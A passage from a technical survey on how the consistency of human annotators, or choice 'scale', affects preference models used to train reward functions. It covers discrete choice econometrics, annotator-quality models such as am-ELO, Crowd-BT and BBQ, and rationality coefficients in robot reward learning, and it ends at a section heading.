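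Entropy is a poor choice of z for pairs of responses. With two options it depends only on the gap between them, so the model just replaces the logistic curve with another curve. Putting the orange-juice estimates into the formula for a pair gives choice shares of 60.3%, 71.4% and 85.9% for gaps of 1, 2 and 3, instead of the logistic 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. Pairwise choices alone could not show whether people found some pairs harder or whether the distribution of their errors had a different shape. Yan and Yoo found the same ambiguity in rankings. Larger sets help a little, because sets with the same gap between the two best options can differ in entropy, but entropy is still calculated entirely from the fitted values.

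Other measures of difficulty have their own problems. Researchers usually cannot observe how difficult people find a choice, and *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* points out that they have assumed objective measures of complexity can stand in for it. Its survey instead asked people to rate the difficulty of each choice. Contu notes in *Essays on Choice Modeling* that researchers do not share a definition of task complexity. A developer would do better to start with features that exist before anyone chooses, such as length, subject and whether the annotator had a reference answer.

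### Response pairs from one model or two

For Olmo 3 (2025), a family of open language models, the Allen Institute for AI paired responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and treated the larger model's as preferred. The choice of models determines the label, so it doesn't depend on how hard the pair is for an annotator to judge. The label is wrong when the smaller model gives the better answer, and how often this happens depends on the quality of the two models. In *SimpleMix*, Li and Khashabi (2025) combined such ready-made pairs from other models with pairs sampled from the model in training. They reported that the model's own pairs helped more with mathematics and coding, while the ready-made pairs helped more with open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This finding concerns which data are useful, and differences in gap, relevance or label quality could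 each explain it.

When people judge the pairs, the smaller gap in quality between two answers from one model is enough to make annotators' choices look noisier. The scale could even be higher for these pairs, because the two answers often share most of their content. An annotator who misjudges the shared part makes the same mistake about both answers, and the mistakes cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of their difference is half what it would be for independent errors of the same size, which doubles the scale.

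The experiments on trade-offs suggest that when annotators compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, the scale depends on how the answers differ. If the strong model's answer is more accurate, clearer and better organised, it resembles a dominant option and the scale may be high. If it is more accurate but much longer and colder, annotators face the kind of trade-off that made Dellaert and colleagues' respondents less consistent.

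A developer can test this with a third response to the same prompt. Suppose annotators prefer answers A₁ and A₂ to a weak reference answer with log-odds of 2.4 and 2.0, respectively. If the scale is constant, the log-odds for A₁ over A₂ should be 0.4, and A₁ should win 59.9% of direct comparisons. If it wins only 55%, the log-odds are 0.2 and annotators are judging the two similar answers at half the scale. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take roughly 5,250 labels for each of the three comparisons, which in practice means pooling many prompts. A reference closer in quality to A₁ and A₂ would reduce the number of labels needed.

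The test can go wrong if annotators differ in consistency. Suppose two groups of equal size have scales of 3 and 1, and two similar answers have true gaps of 2.4 and 2.0 from the reference. The pooled log-odds against the reference are 3.13 and 2.74, which predict 0.39 for the direct comparison, but the pooled value there is 0.77. The similar answers therefore appear to be judged at twice the scale, although neither group treats them differently. The cause is the same compression of large gaps that distorted the earlier pooled fit. Each annotator should therefore judge all three kinds of pair, and the model should include a scale for each annotator.

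### Subject domains

Comparing subject domains is harder because no response belongs to two prompts, so no chain of comparisons connects the domains. A developer has to link them through shared features. Suppose a factual error changes the log-odds by 2 on everyday questions and by 1 on medical ones, and poor organisation changes them by 1 and 0.5. Both ratios are 2, as they would be if annotators judged medical answers at half the scale. They would also be 2 if annotators thought both flaws mattered half as much in medicine. Choices alone cannot rule out the second explanation, even if it seems unlikely. A reward network that takes the prompt as input can also produce this pattern without an explicit scale, by learning smaller reward gaps for medical questions.

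Random assignment can answer the narrower question of whether extra help changes only the scale. The developer could show the same medical pairs to two randomly assigned groups of annotators and give only one group enough time, or a reference answer. If the log-odds increase by the same factor on every pair, a higher scale explains the change. If some majorities reverse, the help has changed what annotators believe about the answers, which a scale cannot describe.

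How tasks are assigned matters because people sort themselves when they can choose. In *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, Burton and Rigby (2012) let respondents choose between sets of three, four or six options. About 30% chose the largest sets, and respondents whose earlier answers were most consistent were the most likely to do so. Similarly, if confident annotators on a labelling platform choose the coding questions, their consistency may make those questions look easy to judge.

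No published study appears to have estimated how the scale of human preference labels varies with subject matter, or with how a developer built the pairs, while holding fixed the value gap between the responses. Agreement rates by subject cannot replace such an estimate, because they also depend on that gap.

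## People who differ in how consistently they choose

Some people choose more consistently than others, even on the same pairs. One annotator may read both responses twice, while another skims them at the end of a shift. To measure this difference, an analyst has to separate each person's scale from their tastes. Choice researchers have disagreed since the late 1990s about whether this is possible. The answer depends largely on what the people are known to have in common, and annotators marking factual answers may share more than customers ordering pizza.

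### The case for a random scale

The usual model of varied tastes is the mixed logit, in which each person has their own weights on the attributes of the options. The analyst estimates how these weights are distributed in the population, usually assuming a normal distribution. From 1999 onwards, Jordan Louviere and several colleagues argued that the assumption of normality is wrong. When they fitted a separate model to each person, the weights did not look normally distributed, and one person's weights often looked like a multiple of another's. Much of the apparent variation in taste would then be variation in scale.

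Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model that allows for both kinds of variation. Louviere was one of the authors, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2010. Person n's weights are

θₙ = sₙβ + γηₙ + (1 − γ)sₙηₙ,

where β contains the average weights, ηₙ is the person's own deviation from them, and sₙ is the person's scale. The deviations have a normal distribution. The scale has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal, and its mean is fixed at 1. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and governs whether personal deviations grow with the scale. At γ = 0, a person with twice the scale has deviations twice as large, and at γ = 1 the scale doesn't affect them. If everyone has sₙ = 1, the formula reduces to the mixed logit. If nobody deviates from the average, it reduces to a scale-only model, in which everyone's weights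 are multiples of the same β. The scale-only model is far simpler. With ten attributes, it needs one parameter for variation between people, while a full mixed logit needs 55.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. The general model had the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, in seven surveys, and the scale-only model had the best in the other three. In a survey of Ashkenazi Jews about genetic tests for Tay-Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis, the plain logit had a log-likelihood of −3,717. Adding one parameter for the spread of the scale raised it to −3,223. The mixed logit reached −2,500 with 66 more parameters than the plain logit, and the general model added two more parameters and gained another 20 units. Its estimates imply that a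 person at the 90th percentile of the scale has weights about 2.9 times as large as a person at the 10th.

The scale-only model achieved 40–71% of the general model's gain in fit in the surveys on medical tests and mobile phones, but only 13–23% in the other surveys. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that people differ more in consistency when the choice is complex. They also tried, with little success, to predict each person's scale from personal characteristics and measures of task complexity.

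The general model's advantage came mostly from people at the two extremes. In one pizza survey, 328 people each answered 32 questions; 24 always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients, 27 always chose the cheaper one, and others seemed to choose almost at random. The general model could reproduce such extreme behaviour, but the mixed logit could not, because a normal distribution puts few people far from the average. Suppose one delivery service switched to fresh ingredients and raised its price by $4. The general model predicted that 8% of people would almost certainly choose it and 5% would almost certainly avoid it, while the mixed logit put practically nobody in either group. Yet the two models predicted nearly the same total demand.

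These customers are weak evidence for differences in scale. If people differed only in scale, they would all trade freshness against price at the same rate, and the most consistent would all choose the same way when the two conflict. The 24 customers and the 27 choose in opposite ways, so their tastes must differ. The random scale helps the model fit them by stretching the distribution of weights, whether or not these customers are unusually consistent.

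Fiebig and colleagues tested whether BIC can detect a random scale, using 80 simulated datasets, half of which had one. BIC was right for 68 of the 80. The Akaike criterion, which penalises parameters less, wrongly indicated a random scale in 19 of the 40 datasets without one. But tastes in those 40 datasets were all normally distributed, so the test shows little about populations in which everyone is equally consistent but tastes are not normal, which is the alternative critics had in mind.

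Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, also found that adding a random scale to the mixed logit improved its fit. But they concluded that ignoring differences in scale may affect practical results, such as willingness to pay, much less than ignoring differences in taste.

### Only the product is identified

Hess and Rose accepted that people may differ in scale but denied that these models can measure it. As with any single source, one person's choices identify only the product θₙ = sₙβₙ, and even unlimited choices from everyone would reveal only how θₙ is distributed. A larger scale makes all of a person's weights larger, so the weights are correlated across people. A mixed logit with correlated weights can already represent this. Multiplying a random scale by random tastes produces another distribution for θₙ, and a better fit may simply reflect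 that distribution's shape.

Fiebig and colleagues partly concede this, describing random weights and a random scale as different ways of specifying one distribution. Hess and Rose argue that this is the only correct interpretation of Fiebig and colleagues' model.

Hess and Rose illustrate the argument with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They fitted several distributions for the two weights, with and without a random scale.

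| Distribution of tastes | Log-likelihood without random scale | Log-likelihood with random scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

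Each random scale adds one parameter. With normal tastes, the gain is about 300 units, which is very large for one parameter. This could be because people differ in consistency, or because multiplying by a lognormal scale gives the taste distribution a more flexible shape. The normal distribution is a poor choice here, since the correlated version without a random scale implies that about 37% of travellers prefer longer journeys.

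This difference in flexibility disappears when tastes are lognormal. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so adding a random scale to the correlated model allows no new distribution shapes. Its log-likelihood rises by only 2.8 units, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. Adding a random scale to the uncorrelated model raises its log-likelihood by 136.4 units, because the shared scale makes the tastes correlated. The uncorrelated model then fits as well as the correlated model does without a random scale.

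The data provide little information about the size of differences in scale. The two lognormal models with a random scale fit almost equally well, but differences in scale account for about 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the time weight in the uncorrelated model and less than 1% in the correlated one. The correlated model uses four parameters to describe three quantities, the variances of the two weights and their covariance, so many combinations of parameter values give exactly the same predictions.

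Assuming that everyone has the same tastes would settle the split, but it changes the estimated trade-off between time and money. The estimated value of travel time falls from 37.91 kroner an hour in the plain logit to 8.65 in the scale-only model, because the scale-only model can fit the variation between people only by multiplying the time and money weights by the same factor.

### Correlation that does not come from scale

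Many applications of the generalized model make the weaker assumption that tastes vary but a person's deviation on one attribute is unrelated to their deviation on another. Hess and Train (2017) point out in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that the scale is then the model's only source of correlation. With ten attributes, one parameter has to account for all 45 correlations between weights.

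In their example, people who respond strongly to rebates on energy-efficient appliances may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which creates a positive correlation between the weights on the two incentives. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which creates a negative correlation. If some people also pay more attention to all the listed incentives, this difference in scale makes the correlation more positive. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.3 sees only the net effect. A model that attributes all correlation to scale will usually report a significant scale parameter, even if everybody is equally consistent.

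An analyst can test whether the pattern of correlations is compatible with scale alone by comparing the restricted model with one that has free correlations and the same distribution for each weight. If the test does not reject the restriction, the analyst can conclude only that scale could be the sole source of correlation, according to Hess and Train. There may be too little data to detect other sources, as with the simulated groups that passed the Swait–Louviere test despite having different tastes.

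Hess and Train also object that Fiebig and colleagues did not usually scale the constants attached to particular options, such as a general reluctance to take a medical test. Fiebig and colleagues left them unscaled because some people nearly always chose the same option, which made the estimated spread of the scale enormous when the constants were scaled too. But extra noise should shrink every weight, including the constants. Hess and Train argue that a parameter that affects only some of the weights no longer measures scale.

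### Extra information about the person

Hess and Rose exempt two main kinds of model from their argument. One is the heteroscedastic logit, which ties the scale to observed features. The other adds a second measurement that depends on the same scale, as Hess and Amanda Stathopoulos did in 2011 when they linked each respondent's scale to separate indicators of how engaged the respondent was with the survey.

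The first exception requires care if the scale has a random component. Hess and Train warn that a coefficient linking age to scale, for example, will still capture any other variation in the weights that is related to age.

Hess and Rose briefly mention another way to separate taste from scale, which researchers rarely use. If a taste parameter enters utility nonlinearly, changing it may have a different effect from changing the scale. Suppose the utility of a payment x is s·x^b. Doubling s doubles every difference in utility, while changing b alters the differences between small payments relative to those between large ones. If this formula is right, researchers could estimate s and b separately from choices over a wide range of payments.

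### Annotators who judge the same items

Another kind of extra information is available when people judge the same items and agree on their relative value. Annotator k's log-odds of choosing item i over item j are then

log-odds = sₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

with the same scores r for every annotator. As with the careful and hurried groups, the choices determine only the ratios between scales, so the analyst must fix one scale or their average. This is the scale-only model again, but with a separate estimate for each known annotator instead of a distribution for the population. It is also the joint model from the Swait–Louviere test, with each annotator as a separate source.

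Hess and Rose said that choices alone cannot separate differences in consistency from differences in preference. Assuming that annotators share the same scores makes this separation possible. With enough labels per annotator, an analyst can test the assumption by checking whether a single ratio between two annotators' log-odds fits every pair they both labeled.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, applied such a model to early comparisons from the Arena website. Chatbot rankings often use the Elo system from chess, which updates the scores after every comparison, so the scores depend on the order of the records. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the likelihood of all the records together, a method they call m-ELO. Their am-ELO method also estimates each annotator's scale, θₖ, which they call ability.

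Because these scales can be negative, reversing both the whole ranking and the sign of every scale leaves the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues require the scales to add up to 1, which fixes both their size and their direction. In doing so, they assume that most annotators label responsibly. Without this constraint, five training runs from random starting points produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

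A negative value means the annotator tends to choose the item with the lower score. It cannot be a scale in the random utility model, because more noise can only bring choices closer to 50–50. Such an annotator may have misread the instructions, be trying to corrupt the ranking, or want something different from a chatbot than the other annotators do. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that if two annotators label the same comparisons, the one with the higher estimate agrees more closely with the overall ranking. The estimate therefore measures agreement with the other annotators, and measures consistency only if they all share the same scores.

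Their data came from 33,000 conversations collected between April and June 2023. They kept only annotators with at least 50 records, which left 42 people, 20 chatbots and 4,321 records, about 13% of the original data. The results therefore don't cover most of the site's visitors. The restriction is understandable, because estimates of an annotator's scale are imprecise when there are few labels. If an annotator's scale is 1 and the chatbots' known scores differ by 1, the standard error of the estimated scale is about 0.32 with 50 labels and 0.71 with 10.

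The gains in prediction were modest. Mean squared error fell from 0.1234 for m-ELO to 0.1208 for am-ELO, and the area under the curve, which measures how well a method ranks likely wins above likely losses, rose from 0.7503 to 0.7581. These gains are about as large as the reported spreads (roughly 0.003 and 0.007).

Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit when they deliberately corrupted the labels of up to half of the annotators. am-ELO's ranking was about 30% as inconsistent with the original ranking as those of the other two methods, except when they turned every label into a tie, which hardly affected any method's ranking. am-ELO also identified the corrupted annotators with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 90%. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.005, about a fifth of the average scale, increased the F1 score to as much as 95%.

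The "random" corruption makes this task easier than it sounds. It changed every win into a tie or a loss with equal probability. If a tie counts as half a win, an original win becomes a quarter of a win on average, and an original loss becomes three quarters. These labels weakly reverse the original preferences, which pushes the estimate below zero. An annotator who really tossed a coin would have an expected estimate near zero, so a cutoff at zero would miss about half of such annotators.

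### Annotators who sometimes reverse or guess

Earlier work on crowdsourcing described unreliable annotators differently. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed Crowd-BT for building "gold-standard" rankings from the labels of paid online workers. Its annotator parameter η is the probability of agreeing with the true preference on a pair. If Δ is the score gap between A and B, the probability of choosing A is

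P(A over B) = η·σ(Δ) + (1 − η)·σ(−Δ).

At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5 both answers are equally likely whatever the gap, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. At η = 0 the annotator reverses every preference, and the model flips the labels and uses them as evidence.

Chen and colleagues chose this parameter partly because a variance cannot distinguish people who guess from people who reverse their answers. If the scale must be positive, the model can only shrink it towards zero in both cases, as it did for the 68 respondents in the wildlife survey. Crowd-BT needs no rule for the size of η, because η must lie between 0 and 1 and the best possible annotator has a scale of 1. But reversing all the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η gives the same predictions, so the model needs a rule for direction. Chen and colleagues start the fitting with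 η = 1 for everyone, which relies on most annotators doing better than chance. Where that is doubtful, they suggest estimating the starting values from a few pairs with known answers.

When two items are close in quality, an annotator with η = 0.8 behaves almost exactly like one with a scale of 0.6. As with randomly reversed labels, the two annotators differ when one item is clearly better.

| Score gap | Choice of better item at s = 1 | Crowd-BT with η = 0.8 | Scale of 0.6 |
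|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 91.7% |

An annotator who finds fine distinctions difficult should still recognise an obviously bad answer, which fits the last column. One who stops reading every few questions makes mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike, which fits Crowd-BT. An analyst can tell the two apart by looking at each annotator's errors on the easiest pairs, but only if there are enough of those pairs for the errors to show.

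Chen and colleagues combined the model with a method for choosing the next pair and the next annotator. The method uses some questions to test annotators on pairs whose order is already fairly certain, and others to resolve uncertain pairs. Chen and colleagues report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the total labelling cost. This saving comes from the choice of questions as well as the annotator parameter.

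Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use a related model called BBQ. With probability q, an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise the annotator tosses a coin:

P(A over B) = q·σ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2.

Setting q = 2η − 1 turns this into the Crowd-BT formula, so the two models describe better-than-chance annotators in the same way. BBQ cannot represent worse-than-chance annotators, because q cannot be negative. BBQ also differs in estimation, since it uses prior distributions for q and the item scores, which keep the estimates moderate when an annotator has given few labels, and its fitting algorithm never worsens the fit from one step to the next.

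Aczel and colleagues compared the methods by repeatedly resampling annotators from eight datasets and counting how often each method's top item matched that of a reference ranking. The methods differed most in a study of 28 image-compression models, where only some annotators had passed checks of their eyesight and screens.

| Annotators in the image study | Bradley–Terry without annotator quality | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
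|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Modelling annotator quality made a large difference when the annotators were poor but little when they were good. However, all three methods recovered the full ranking about equally well. Among unscreened annotators, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.843 for BBQ and about 0.837 for the other two. The comparison used a simplified implementation of Crowd-BT by Google Research. Since BBQ and Crowd-BT treat better-than-chance annotators identically, BBQ's advantage over Crowd-BT probably comes from the priors and the fitting method. Aczel and colleagues disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which sells such evaluations and paid for the image study.

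### Different tastes mistaken for noise

All these methods rate an annotator by agreement with scores estimated mainly from other people's choices. In the image study, some unscreened annotators agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. BBQ gave them low quality scores, and Aczel and colleagues treat this as a success, which it is if these people had poor displays or answered carelessly. But if they preferred smooth images while most people preferred sharp ones, the method has removed a minority view as if it were noise.

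Suppose response A is always more accurate than response B, but A is warmer in only half the pairs and B is warmer in the rest. Most annotators care only about accuracy, which is worth 2 to them, so they choose A 88.1% of the time. One annotator also values warmth at 2, and so chooses A 98.2% of the time when A is warmer and 50% of the time when B is, for an average of 74.1%. If the scores reflect accuracy alone, the best single scale for this annotator is 0.53. The annotator therefore appears about half as consistent as the others, even though the random error in each choice is the same size.

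The consequences are worse when the minority is large, because its labels also help to determine the scores. Suppose 60% of annotators value accuracy at 2 and ignore warmth, while the other 40% value warmth at 2 and ignore accuracy. All of them judge equal numbers of pairs that differ only in accuracy and pairs that differ only in warmth. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit values accuracy at 0.99 and warmth at 0.63. If the model also estimates a scale for each annotator, the best fit values accuracy at 2 and warmth at 0, exactly as the majority does, and gives the minority a scale of 0, which means it models their choices as random.

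Adding annotator scales lowers the average loss from 0.615 to 0.595, so a developer who looked only at the fit would consider them an improvement. If the two groups' shares were reversed, warmth would be worth 2 and accuracy nothing. The pooled model is also misspecified, but its reward still includes both warmth and accuracy.

A better check is to fit separate weights for each annotator and see whether they are proportional to the shared ones. In this example, separate weights would lower the loss to 0.529. If the shared scores are known, about 25 labels from a member of the minority would usually be enough to reject the hypothesis that this person differs only in scale. Fitting a reward with 50 features would require many more labels per person, or grouping annotators who can plausibly share weights.

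Repeating questions can also help distinguish annotators in the minority from those who guess, because people can be consistent with themselves without agreeing with others. A member of the minority would give the same answer twice on 79% of the pairs that differ in warmth, while someone who guesses would do so on 50%. About 20 repeated pairs would usually be enough to tell them apart. This works only if annotators don't remember their first answers and the pairs differ in something they care about. On pairs that differ only in accuracy, the minority's answers would look like guesses.

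Whether to assume shared scores depends on what the ranking is for. Chen and colleagues assumed that the order they wanted to recover existed independently of the annotators. An annotator who disagrees about the reading difficulty of a text is probably wrong, but there is less reason to think so of someone who disagrees about how warm a chatbot should be. Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms could pay annotators in proportion to their estimated ability, but on questions of taste this would pay people to predict the majority's answer instead of giving their own.

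### Annotator types in anonymous comparisons

These checks require a record of which annotator gave each label. Without that record, a developer cannot identify a mixture of annotator types from binary comparisons, as Chidambaram and colleagues proved in 2025.

The simplest case has three responses and one label per person. Suppose half the population ranks them A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. If nobody makes mistakes, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B, or if everyone answers at random. Even with unlimited labels of this kind, we cannot tell whether the population contains two groups with firm and opposite tastes or has no preferences at all, so we cannot separate taste from scale.

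Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish these populations, since people in the first would give only two of the six possible rankings and people who guess would give all six equally often. Collecting several comparisons from each person also helps, because it shows which answers occur together. In the first population, for example, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. But with only a few comparisons per person, different mixtures of types can still produce the same joint patterns. A developer can rule out some mixtures by assuming, for instance, that there are only two types or that tastes are normally distributed, but the conclusion then depends partly on that assumption.

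*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express no preference at all. An annotator who must choose between two poems may have no opinion and click on either. BBQ treats guessing as a fixed habit of the person, but the same annotator may have firm opinions about code. Removing the poem labels would be right if the annotator knows nothing about poetry. But if the poems are equally good, an even split in the labels is accurate, and a filter that keeps only confident or unanimous pairs would discard it.

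## Demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands given to robots

A person's consistency can also depend on the kind of feedback they give. Someone who steers a robot clumsily may still find it easy to say which of two recorded movements is better. Researchers who teach robots want to learn one reward function from both kinds of feedback and from others, such as pressing a stop button.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

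Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common model for such evidence. The analyst specifies a set of options C that the person could have chosen from, and a rule ψ that translates each option into a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through. If r gives the reward of a trajectory and β is the rationality coefficient (the scale s), the probability that the person chooses option c is

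P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β·r(ψ(c′))).

Jeon and colleagues model human feedback as a choice among options that each correspond to robot trajectories. When the options are two trajectories, the model is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When someone can switch a robot off, the options are to do so, which makes the robot stay still, or to do nothing, which lets it follow its planned trajectory. If the person switches it off, the robot learns that its plan was probably worse than staying still. The same model covers physical corrections, spoken instructions and the state in which people have left a room.

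They also give a reason for the formula's shape. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the distributions over choices with this average shortfall, the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about the person beyond the shortfall. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the analyst can multiply their probabilities, with a separate coefficient βᵢ for each:

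P(c₁, …, cₙ) = ∏ᵢ exp(βᵢ·r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ_{c in Cᵢ} exp(βᵢ·r(ψᵢ(c))).

This resembles the joint model of survey and market choices, except that the data sources are different kinds of feedback. But when Jeon and colleagues combined feedback in their experiments, they treated every answer as a strict constraint on the reward, which amounts to setting β to infinity.

The model is riskier when the person never sees a list of options, because the analyst then has to guess which options the person considered. Suppose someone knows of two routes, worth 1 and 0, and takes the better one 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to β = 1. If the analyst assumes that this person also considered three more routes worth 0, the best-fitting β is 2.4. A wrong option set can therefore look like a difference in how consistently people choose.

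### Three likelihoods

Earlier work usually set β to 1 or another constant for all feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether using a separate β for each kind of feedback makes a practical difference. Their simulated robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. The reward consists of four numbers, one per colour, whose squares sum to 1.

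In a demonstration, the person steers the robot from a given starting point, making one noisy choice at each step:

P(demonstration) = ∏ₜ exp(β·Q(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(sₜ, b)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the rewards the person can expect afterwards. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with β as the scale, so the probability of preferring trajectory A to B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

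For a stop, the person sees the robot's planned trajectory and chooses the time t at which to end it. If R(t) is the reward collected by then and T is the last step,

P(t) = exp(β·R(t)) / Σₖ exp(β·R(k)), for k = 0, …, T.

For example, if the reward collected at five successive times is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 stops the robot at the best moment 49.8% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so 90.5% of the time.

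Equal coefficients do not imply equal error rates. With β = 1, people get a comparison with a gap of 2 right 88.1% of the time, far more often than they choose the best moment in the stopping example. In a demonstration, someone who chooses the best action 90% of the time at each step has only a 7% chance of completing 25 steps without a mistake.

### Calibration on a known reward

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give the person a reward function and ask for feedback as if it were the person's own. Because the reward is known, they can choose the β that makes the person's answers most probable. They use four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five queries each, which gives 20 answers per kind of feedback. The robot then makes five queries about an unknown reward. It starts with 1,000 candidate rewards, updates the probability of each, and plans with the average.

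The measure of success is regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot fails to achieve. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

With simulated people who followed the model exactly, the fitted coefficient worked almost as well as the true one. The default of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that value implied. The average error in the fitted coefficient was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. These averages may not show how accurate the fit is for a typical person, because accuracy depends on the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is 1, even 20 comparisons with ideally chosen gaps give a standard error of about 0.34.

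Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared too much about the most intense moments, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations with the first two biases combined, the regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors were between 0.08 and 0.12, so the gain from fitting is large but imprecisely estimated. Fitting did not help with demonstrations from optimistic or pessimistic people, and it helped little with stop commands from short-sighted people.

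### Why overestimates usually do more harm

Assuming too high a coefficient β makes the robot give mistakes too much weight. Suppose the only possible rewards are the true one and its exact opposite, and both are equally likely at first. A person with β = 0.1 for demonstrations demonstrates the worse of two routes whose true rewards differ by 2. The same person has β = 1 for comparisons and correctly chooses the better of two options whose true rewards differ by 1. With the right coefficients, the robot gives the true reward a probability of 69%. If it assumes β = 1 for both, the bad demonstration outweighs the good comparison and the probability falls to 27%. If it uses the right coefficient for demonstrations but assumes β = 0.5 for comparisons, the probability is 57%, so the robot is less certain but still favours the true reward.

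Ghosal and colleagues support the general claim with three propositions about the assumed coefficient, β̂:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂.
2. The robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases. At zero it learns nothing from a choice, and as β̂ grows without limit it rules out every reward under which the choice was a mistake.
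3. If the person makes a mistake that costs d, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂d), a bound that falls exponentially as β̂ increases.

The first proposition is too strong. Suppose a person values red tiles at 0.8 and blue tiles at 0.6, and correctly prefers a path with one red tile to a path with one blue tile. With β̂ = 1, this choice has a probability of 55.0% under the true reward but 80.4% under a reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue, so maximum likelihood favours the wrong reward. However, if the queries cover all possible trade-offs evenly, unlimited answers from a perfectly consistent person recover the right reward for any positive β̂. A low coefficient is then harmless, as the proposition was meant to show.

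The third proposition explains most of the damage. Under the true reward, a mistake on a comparison with a gap of 1 has a probability of 26.9% when β̂ = 1, but only 0.7% when β̂ = 5. As β̂ approaches infinity, a single mistake rules out the true reward. Consistent with this, in simulations with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought its regret closer to that of the fitted coefficient, while raising it to 5 increased the difference.

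Choosing a low coefficient when in doubt is not always safer. If the true coefficient and the reward gap are both 1, the true reward has an average loss of 0.58 per comparison. Assuming a coefficient of 4 raises the loss to 1.09, while assuming 0.25 raises it only to 0.64. But with a gap of 5, where people rarely make mistakes, the low value raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.26 and the high value raises it only to 0.13. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimates also increased the error in the rewards themselves, although regret barely changed. That error would matter more in a language model trained under a KL penalty.

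### Which kind of feedback is most informative

A robot that can choose its next query should ask for the feedback that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Jeon and colleagues, who treated people as perfectly consistent, found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on β, even when β is the same for all kinds of feedback. Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when β is high and less informative when it is low.

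In a small example, only one colour matters, either red or blue, and it is either good or bad. The robot assigns equal probability to all four possibilities. For a demonstration, the person can choose among eight routes. One seeks red tiles, one avoids them, and two do the same for blue. Each of these four routes is worth 1 if it seeks the colour that matters when that colour is good or avoids it when it is bad, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it concerns the other colour. The remaining four routes are always worth 0. For a comparison, the robot offers only two routes, the one that seeks red and the one that avoids it.

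| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0.18 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.84 bits | 0.50 bits |

A consistent person's demonstration nearly always identifies both the colour and its sign, which gives 2 bits of information, whereas the comparison is useless if blue is the colour that matters. But a very inconsistent person often demonstrates one of the four worthless routes, which the comparison excludes. The demonstration and the comparison are about equally informative at β = 1.4.

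The coefficient therefore affects both which queries the robot asks and how it interprets the answers. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the coefficients used to choose queries was particularly important, because the robot had been underestimating comparisons, its best source of information. In another simulation, the true coefficients were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, but the robot assumed 10 for all three. It still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, so correcting the coefficients used to interpret the answers mattered more.

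### The user study

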